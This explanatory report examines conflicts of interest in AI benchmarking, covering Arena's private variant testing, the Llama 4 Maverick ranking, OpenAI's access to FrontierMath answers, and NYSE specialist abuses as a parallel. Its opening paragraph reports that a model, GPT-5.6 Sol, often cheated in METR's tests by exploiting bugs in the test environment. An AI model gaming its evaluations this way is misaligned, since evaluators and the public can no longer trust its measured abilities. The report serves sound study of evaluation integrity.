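A ranking venue has less room to be lenient than a safety assessor, because rivals can rerun many of its tests and would notice a strange score. But evaluators can honestly disagree about some decisions, such as how to score cheating. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours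 when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. An evaluator worried about its next contract could have published only the highest figure and given a respectable reason.

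## What did the dispute over private testing on Arena show?

The dispute showed that a few developers had privately tested many more models on Arena than their rivals, and that the public could not see this. How much the private testing raised anyone's score is uncertain, because only Arena and the developers know how the unreleased variants scored.

Two events in April 2025 made private testing a public issue. Early in the month, Meta advertised an Arena score from a different model than the one it released. At the end of the month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A month earlier, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* had already warned that some models might fit the formats and subjects popular on Arena too closely.

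### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, over a weekend in early April. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that testers soon noticed the released Maverick did much worse elsewhere than the Arena rank suggested.

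Arena responded on 8 April with a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), saying that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes on Llama 4 and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

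Attractive formatting explains only part of the difference. Arena's style control setting tries to separate the quality of an answer from its presentation. The Decoder noted that the customised model fell from second place to fifth with this setting on, which is still far above the released model's 32nd place. Voters probably liked something else about the customised model too, or the setting missed part of its style. Even a reader who switched on style control would have expected too much of the model that Meta released.

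Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta and perhaps some reason to distance himself from Llama 4. But Meta and Arena both acknowledged that the model ranked on Arena was a special version, so that fact does not depend on his word.

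The Maverick case is the clearest known example of a misleading rank on Arena. The rank was misleading because Arena had listed a version of the model that the public could not get. The case provides little evidence about luck in private testing, because the two versions of Maverick really were different.

### Why Cohere investigated Arena

Cohere, the developer whose researchers led the study, submitted a model called Aya Expanse to Arena in October 2024. The researchers noticed that Arena showed it to voters much less often than the leading commercial models. They asked Arena about this in November and learned during the discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. Arena published a fuller account of its policy in December, which the researchers think was partly a response to their questions. They kept seeing unfamiliar model names on the site, and in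 January they began to collect data.

Cohere had a conflict of interest. It competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI, and most of the study's recommendations would help smaller developers catch up with them. One co-author also worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds models and has them ranked on Arena. Singh and colleagues disclosed Cohere's submissions and explained how these had led to the study.

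Arena had a conflict of interest too. Its reputation rested on the leaderboard it was defending, and the dispute came in the weeks before it raised its first $100 million. It also held the data that could settle most of the argument. The most reliable findings are therefore those that went against the interest of the side reporting them or that the other side did not contest.

### Counting the hidden models

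The study covered 2 million battles (Arena's term for comparisons between two models) and 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of the battles came from data Arena had released, along with some it had given Cohere about Cohere's own models. The leaderboard records ran from January 2024 to April 2025.

Arena removes private tests from its data before release, so the researchers wrote a program that visited the site between January and March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each battle, the program asked both models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model has revealed its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings.

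The researchers found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon seven. Smaller developers such as Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the identification of four of Meta's 27 variants rests on only one or two answers. But the true totals may be higher, because the program could not identify 14 other models. The program also ran in the months before Meta released Llama 4, and another developer might have tested just as many variants before its own launch.

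Arena published a point-by-point reply that disputed much of the study, but not the figure of 27 private variants. Singh and colleagues kept the figure in their abstract for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but no longer named Meta. They wrote that one provider had tested that many variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

### Was private testing secret, and was it fair?

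Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred developers. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could accommodate.

Each side is partly right about secrecy. Arena disclosed in its policy that it tested unreleased models. But it promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants before a release, which implies that the existing version did not. A small laboratory could have read the policy carefully without realising that a rival was comparing 27 models.

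The charge of favouritism is harder to prove. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But this comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the heaviest users in the study, and Cohere says it had never tested privately on Arena before it began the research. The evidence shows that developers used private testing very unequally, but not that Arena ever turned away a developer that asked. Still, being allowed to test privately is of little use to a developer that does not know it is allowed, and Arena decides whose models to test when capacity runs short.

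Arena first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model a developer released, so developers could not simply report their highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that this response did not address the developer's choice of which variant to release. He wanted a footnote beside the leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it had held back.

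### How much did private testing raise scores?

The study's largest figure came from a simulation. The researchers drew scores for imaginary variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and recorded the best score in each batch. In the main text of the May 2025 version, they reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but in an appendix about the same simulation, they reported 50 points from 20.

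A single bell curve of scores cannot produce both results, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives no figure for the gain from testing multiple variants, and neither do the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference.

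Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation, so it could not show what happened on the real leaderboard. The objection is correct, so the figure of 100 points is not a usable estimate. Arena's own figure was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

Arena's 11-point figure covers only the gain from luck. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the study's appendix puts that gain at about 18 points, using a shortcut formula that overstates it. An exact calculation with the same standard error gives 14, so the two sides are close on how much luck can add. They still disagree about the gain from real differences between variants, which depends on how widely the variants' true scores differ. Arena could resolve the question by publishing the spread of scores in a large batch of private tests,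 without saying which model earned which score.

In March 2025, the researchers also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena complained that the researchers had left out the error ranges it had supplied. It gave the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, with a range of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. If these are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time.

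Arena correctly concluded that the gap between the two scores was ordinary statistical noise, which was what the researchers meant to demonstrate. They used identical copies of a model so that only chance could separate the scores, and four other models still landed between them. A developer allowed to see both scores could keep the better one. The practical effect was probably smaller than four places, because Arena's official ranks accounted for overlapping error ranges.

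In a second test, the researchers submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well enough in Cohere's own tests to be candidates for release. On Arena, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the error ranges were about as wide as in the first test, chance would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the difference was probably real. This test was closer to the choice developers face in practice, and its result suggests that Arena's votes can help them make it, but it covered only one pair. The researchers kept the experiment small because every extra variant takes up volunteers' time.

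### Who received the data?

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the prompts sent to models on Arena and Google received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% combined. They based these estimates on the number of battles each developer's models took part in. The estimates cover what developers could have collected, and do not show what they kept or used for training.

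Arena disputed the study's figure for open models, saying the researchers had put open-source models at 8.8% when its own statistics showed open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. In the May 2025 version, the researchers count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which they put at 8.9%. The two groups together come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

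A developer with many models would receive more data than its rivals even if Arena showed every model equally often, so a large share of the data doesn't by itself show favouritism. How often Arena showed individual models is better evidence. On its busiest day in the sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles, and an unreleased Google model called enigma appeared in 52 of 152. The highest rate for any Reka model was 5 in 151.

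These are each developer's highest daily rates, and a developer with 20 models has more chances of an unusually high day than a developer with one. The comparison therefore has a mild form of the problem that the study criticises in private testing. But with samples of 100 to 200 battles, chance cannot explain the difference between 3% and 34%.

Arena's explanation was that it shows new and leading models more often, whoever made them. Cohere's results support this in part. Its two public Aya Expanse models never exceeded about 4% of battles in a day, while its new private variants reached between 7% and 11%. But four of Google's private models reached between 21% and 34%. Newness does not explain the difference between Google's and Cohere's private models, since both were new. Google's models might have been shown more because they were among the best, but outsiders could not check this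 because the scores of private models were secret.

### Does Arena data help a model win?

To measure how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy's answers with those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the copy with no Arena data 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% Arena data 42.7% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data 49.9% of the time.

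The study's abstract describes this as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of new prompts and human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on material much like the test. Arena is right on this point, as nobody has shown that training on Arena data would improve a model's win rate with human voters by nearly as much.

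The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that Arena's prompts have enough in common for training on some of them to help with others. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. Recurring prompts add to the advantage. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. How much this helps on the real leaderboard is unknown.

It is unclear whether that advantage reflects a real improvement. The three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, so Arena data did not improve their scores. The researchers took this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. But a model could get better at answering open-ended requests, which many customers would value, without learning more facts for a multiple-choice exam.

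The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking instead at OpenRouter, a service through which businesses use models from many developers. It ranks the models by how much customers use them. These customers have a reason to choose carefully because their own products depend on the models. Willison saw promise in the idea but noted that one very large customer could shift the ranking by changing models. Price also affects the ranking, and a free version of a DeepSeek model was among the five most used that month.

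### Models that quietly disappeared

Arena listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, with an average of ten or fewer. Even if all 47 were among those 205, Arena had almost stopped showing at least 158 others without listing them as retired.

Arena did not dispute this finding, and promised to mark retired models clearly. It had good reasons to retire many of them, since developers withdraw old models and visitors prefer new ones. But outsiders could not tell why Arena had retired a given model.

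The evidence that retirement favoured commercial developers is weaker. Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Differences in age or performance could explain a gap that small, and the researchers did not compare models of similar age and rank.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of April 2026.

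| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted: only the developer sees the result, and it can withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted: every developer may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena keeps the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons |
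| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Partly adopted: models normally have equal chances, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

LMArena quickly produced the list of retired models. In a mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company promised to record every retirement from 15 June and told developers that they could all test several variants. Telling them addressed the complaint that only some developers knew this, but it did not limit those that tested the most.

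Arena also changed how it labels early scores. In its reply to the study, it said it planned to call a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Under the 2026 policy, every model that a developer tested anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" label, even if the developer tested only one. But Arena now removes the label after "enough" new votes and doesn't give a number. It also doesn't say whether it then discards the votes from the private test. Discarding them would remove the benefit of a lucky result.

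Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which was not among the five recommendations. This requirement responds to the Maverick episode, where it would have forced Meta either to disclose the customised model or to make a false statement. Enforcing it still depends on someone noticing a difference between the two models. Arena can run an open-weight model itself, but a developer that serves a model from its own computers can alter it without any visible sign. Arena's policy mentions no check for such changes, such as the unnamed accounts that Artificial Analysis uses.

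Arena has a case for keeping private scores private. If every weak result became public, developers might stop bringing unreleased models to the site, and visitors would lose early access to them. That argument is weaker against Willison's request for the number of variants tested, which the policy does not require to be disclosed. A note that a leading model was the best of 27 would reveal little about the other 26, and readers would know to treat its first score with caution.

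Arena now promises the public less access to its data than it did in 2025. In its mid-2025 policy, it promised that from 1 July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data", though it may publish more. With only a fraction of the votes, an outsider could test Arena's method but could not recompute the current ranking or count how often each developer's models appeared. The 2025 policy also limited each private tester's sample to 20% of the votes, and the 2026 policy sets no such limit.

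## What happened when developers paid for benchmarks they were then scored on?

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, then advertised a new model by citing the model's score on it. The public learned of OpenAI's support on the day the company announced the model, and learned about a month later that the company had the answers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but nobody outside the company could check the score it had announced.

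### Who knew that OpenAI had paid

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be hard to cheat on. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November, with hundreds of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The paper that described the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

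On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI updated the paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The update did not mention money or access to the problems. Those details became public in January, when Fortune (2025) described the affair as a benchmarking scandal.

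Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* attributes the delay to the contract, which required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch, so for six weeks readers had no reason to think a developer was involved in the test.

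The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI did not tell them consistently, and many did not know. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems, according to an online post that The Decoder cites. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential without knowing that OpenAI would receive them. Anyone who would have declined to work for a developer therefore lost the chance to refuse. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

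### What OpenAI could have done with the answers

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It can see all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else, including rival developers.

OpenAI ran the December test itself on a 180-problem version of the benchmark. Under the terms Epoch AI describes, OpenAI had the solutions to all 180 problems.

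Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the material. *The Benchmark Trap* criticises the lack of a written promise and argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but Epoch AI would still have needed a way to inspect OpenAI's training data.

A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out other uses. A developer can test many experimental versions of a model on the same problems and keep working on those that do best. This can raise the score even if no version is trained on the problems, much as choosing among private variants can on Arena. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders can't confirm this.

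Epoch AI planned to use a holdout set as its main safeguard, with questions kept from everyone who could train on them. In January, Besiroglu said such a set existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the new problems. In a fuller statement, Epoch AI confirmed that the set was unfinished and said OpenAI would receive its 50 questions but not the solutions.

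### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) pointed out that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December. OpenAI had tested a version of o3 that it never released, and Epoch AI now used 290 problems instead of 180.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that such gaps may also arise because OpenAI gave its models more computing time or used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying the company had made the released model cheaper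 to run and more useful in general.

The larger set of problems probably explains only part of the fall. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Suppose the larger set kept all the original problems except ten that Epoch AI made public. The same performance would earn at least 35 correct answers out of 290, or 12%, even if o3 failed every new problem. Unless the new problems were far harder, the changes to the model and its settings must also have contributed to the fall.

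The smaller model o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%, and quotes Epoch AI as saying it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. When a developer runs a test itself, readers may not be able to tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the setup.

The lower score is not evidence of cheating. If anything, it suggests that the released o3 had not memorised many answers, since a model that had should have scored well above 10% no matter who ran the test. But it is weak evidence about the version that OpenAI tested in December.

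### What the held-back problems show

A model trained on a benchmark's answers should do better on those questions than on equally hard ones whose answers its developer has never had. Epoch AI has reported this comparison for several later OpenAI models. The benchmark now has two parts. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research problems.

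Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists how many unpublished problems and solutions OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

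| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company had never received. Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence GPT-5.2 Pro had trained on the answers. That conclusion is fair, but the gap is oddly large. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The held-back problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI did receive. The three Tier 4 results are also not independent, because newer models tend to solve many of the same problems as older ones.

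On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems held back, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. The data are consistent with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, so the test could detect wholesale memorisation but might easily miss a modest benefit.

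Testing rivals' models on the same two groups of problems would help explain the gap. If models from Google and Anthropic also did 30 points better on the held-back Tier 4 problems, those problems would probably be easier. If only OpenAI's models showed some other pattern, its access would be a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's three posts do not give this breakdown for rivals' models.

A holdout set also becomes less secret with use, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. This risk led Epoch AI to test a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers. But it tested GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI could in principle have kept the questions, although it would not have received Epoch AI's solutions that way.

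### Money, access or secrecy?

OpenAI's funding was the least damaging part of the arrangement. Epoch AI might not have been able to pay for such a difficult test without a sponsor, and it approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. If OpenAI had paid openly and received only the published scores, readers would have had little reason to distrust the 25% score.

OpenAI's access made the score weaker evidence. Even if Epoch AI had announced the whole arrangement in November, readers would still have had to trust OpenAI not to use the answers. They could have discounted the score, but they would have had no way to know by how much.

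Secrecy harmed the mathematicians, who could not make an informed choice, and readers, who did not know to be cautious. It also hurt Epoch AI's reputation. The Decoder argued that the lack of openness did not in itself make FrontierMath a worse benchmark. That is true of its problems, but a benchmark's usefulness also depends on people trusting its scores, and many had trusted these because they mistakenly believed that no developer had the answers.

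### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It now states on its results pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also disclosed that the developer xAI had paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI published the model's score, which was 2% on Tier 4.

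Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It gives the size of most large donations, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not what the developers paid. Readers therefore can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on any one developer.

The benchmark also contained errors that disclosure did not fix. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find because few people could examine the problems, but models could have trained on a public test.

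OpenAI's role continued in 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of contracts, which includes a FrontierMath data audit for the company that year. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took first place on the corrected version of the benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Scores were higher than before the correction, but the models ranked in a similar order. A developer's access to the answers does not guarantee it first place, though it could still have raised OpenAI's scores.

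Epoch AI chose different terms for its next benchmark, Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026 and owns outright, according to its *About FrontierMath*. The questions are unsolved, so there are no answers to leak. Epoch AI sells anyone access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

These checking programs could still give a buyer an advantage, because the buyer can check thousands of attempts privately and use the results to improve its model, while rivals have to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs. But a model can succeed only by producing something new to mathematics, and Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI has solved it. An unfair advantage would distort the comparison between developers more than it would exaggerate what AI can do.

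Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that needs no privileged access. The benchmark's 68 unsolved problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, are public, and so is the testing code. A model must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first test, each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. An unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

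Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five. It reported these results separately and kept the official score at two out of 68. Counting extra attempts for only one developer's model would have made the comparison unfair. Solutions will eventually appear in training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

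Open problems work well for ranking models on mathematics because a computer can check a new proof. They would be much less useful for medical advice or office work, where someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI also advertised o3 with its score on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's set of abstract puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public puzzles that ARC-AGI provides for training, as the rules allowed. ARC Prize then tested o3 on 100 separate, unpublished puzzles, and o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit. ARC Prize disclosed the training when it announced the result.

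OpenAI's access to training puzzles did much less damage than its access to the FrontierMath answers, because readers knew what OpenAI had trained on and the organisation that reported the score had run the test. Some readers would still have preferred a score from a model with no special preparation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize found the released o3 performed significantly worse on ARC-AGI than the December version. OpenAI had not commissioned ARC-AGI, so this result makes it more likely that changes to the model caused much of the fall in o3's FrontierMath score.

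Independent testing was useful again in September 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 98.6% on a newer version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in its draft announcement, but 99.99% in the published one. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal. ARC Prize's own assessment was 99.9%, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's revised figure.

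Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, has a less direct tie to developers through Scale AI, which created it with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) groups it with FrontierMath as a test that holds back questions to limit contamination. The exam's creators published most of the questions and kept others private to check whether models had merely learned the public ones.

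Scale has a conflict of interest because it also sells training data. It knows the private questions, and its customers would benefit from training data that resembled them. Scale could supply such data without meaning to, for example by hiring the same experts to write both. No public evidence shows that this has happened. The partnership was public from the start, but outsiders cannot assess the remaining risk without knowing which Scale employees can see the private questions and what data Scale sells.

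### When developers write the tests

A developer that writes its own benchmark has more control than OpenAI had over FrontierMath. It can choose the tasks, write the marking rules, run the models and decide whether to publish. Yet Anthropic's model came first in the initial results OpenAI published for GDPval, its own test of office work, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not simply design the test to make itself look best.

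It is weaker evidence about developers' benchmarks in general, because outsiders do not see the tests a developer abandons, and a company might be more willing to publish a defeat when it expects its next model to win. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 came first on FrontierScience, another OpenAI benchmark. That result does not prove bias, because GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version, also set a record on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and solved half of the problems OpenAI had never received.

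Developers also run rivals' models for comparisons in their own announcements, and these scores can be unstable. Fortune found that in OpenAI's post about Astra, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol also fell and recovered, but by much less. These changes may have been honest corrections. Still, a reader who saw the post in the afternoon would have got a worse impression of Anthropic's model than one who read it the next day, and neither could have known which figure was right without an independent test.

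## How did New York Stock Exchange specialists use their privileged position?

Between 1999 and 2003, specialists at all seven specialist firms on the New York Stock Exchange traded for themselves when they should have matched customers' orders with each other. The exchange's rules banned this, and its computers recorded the trades. The abuse continued because the exchange, which had to police its own members, seldom looked for it and barely punished what it found.

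### Agent and dealer

Customers' orders for a stock went to the trading-floor post of the specialist firm that handled it, where most appeared on an electronic workstation called the display book. The specialist matched buyers with sellers as their agent and also traded the stock as a dealer, using the firm's money.

Specialists held both roles so that they could limit sharp price swings. If many customers wanted to sell and few wanted to buy, the price could fall sharply before more buyers arrived, so the exchange expected the specialist to buy some of the shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), an order against the exchange, calls this the affirmative obligation. Specialists also had a negative obligation to trade for themselves only when an orderly market reasonably required it. If one customer's order could meet another's, the specialist had to match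 them and stay out of the trade.

The exchange had already acted on a related conflict. In 1986, as larger securities firms increasingly became affiliates of specialist firms, it adopted a rule requiring organisational separation between the two, according to the SEC (2008). But the same person on the floor still acted as both agent and dealer.

### Two ways to profit from customers' orders

The figures in the next two examples are invented. Suppose one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy 1,000, both at the best price available. The quoted prices are $20.00 for sellers and $20.05 for buyers. The specialist should match the two customers, perhaps at $20.03. Instead, the specialist buys the shares at $20.00 and immediately sells them at $20.05, earning $50 for the specialist's firm. The seller receives $30 less than in a direct match, and the buyer pays $20 more. Regulators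 call this interpositioning. It carries almost no risk because the specialist can see the second order before filling the first.

Trading ahead is a less certain way to profit. Suppose a customer wants to sell 1,000 shares of another stock at the best price available, and a buyer is ready to pay $30.00. The specialist also owns the stock and wants to sell, so it sells 1,000 of its own shares to the buyer and leaves the customer waiting. The price then falls, and the customer's shares sell for $29.90. The customer has lost $100, and the specialist has avoided the same loss. If the price had risen, the customer would have gained from the delay. Some customers who had set a price limit never traded and eventually cancelled their orders.

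### What the firms paid

In March 2004, the SEC and the exchange announced settlements with five of the seven firms for $241.8 million (SEC, 2004). They settled with the other two in July for $5.2 million (SEC, 2004). In total, the firms paid about $247 million into a fund for injured customers, of which $157.6 million was repaid gains and $89.4 million was penalties. The SEC put the harm to customers at more than $158 million. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

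All seven firms were involved in interpositioning, but the regulators found that it was concentrated in a few stocks and among a small number of specialists at each firm. None of the firms had a reasonable system for detecting or preventing the trades.

The exchange pointed out that the illegal profits were tiny compared with its business. The New York Sun's *Fifteen Traders Charged With Improper Trading* gives the exchange's figures as $155 million in illegal profits over five years and $50 trillion in trades over the same period, or about $3 for every million dollars traded. The comparison helps explain why customers seldom noticed, but it is a poor defence, because the practice was profitable through taking a few cents a share from a very large number of trades.

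### How the exchange's policing failed

In June 1999, the SEC found that the exchange had failed to stop illegal trading by independent floor brokers, who carried out orders for other firms. The SEC gave the exchange twelve months to improve its surveillance of everyone on the floor, including specialists. The exchange made some improvements, but the 2000 edition of its surveillance manual put less emphasis on interpositioning than the 1998 and 1999 editions.

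The exchange's main detection system dated from the late 1980s and raised an alert only when a suspicious trade passed certain thresholds. For example, a specialist who traded ahead of a customer's order set off an alert only if the order had been visible on the display book for 90 seconds, a limit the exchange later cut to 60. The exchange's internal auditors warned in 1999 that the 90-second limit made it more likely that self-interested trading "would remain undetected".

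Under the other threshold, the system ignored trades made when the specialist's quoted buying and selling prices were less than 6.25 cents apart. This had made sense when 6.25 cents, a sixteenth of a dollar, was the smallest step by which prices could move. But the exchange kept the threshold for nearly a year and a half after stocks began trading in one-cent steps, and in June 2002 lowered it only to five cents. Before that change, the $50 trade in the example above would have set off no alert, because the quotes were five cents apart. An employee who tested a narrower threshold in 2001 and 2002 found that it produced many more alerts.

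Until June 2002, analysts generally reviewed each firm's alerts for one randomly chosen day a month, and usually had to examine no more than three alerts. If the system had produced no alerts for that day, they sometimes did no review. The internal auditors had recommended in 1996 that the system cover a whole week before an analyst picked a day. The surveillance department agreed that year but took six years to make the change.

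Even so, the system produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 through 2002. Surveillance staff told the SEC that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations, yet they referred only about 200 for investigation. In April 1999, the analysts referred none of the more than 100 alerts for one firm or the almost 200 for another, over 40 of which were in a single stock.

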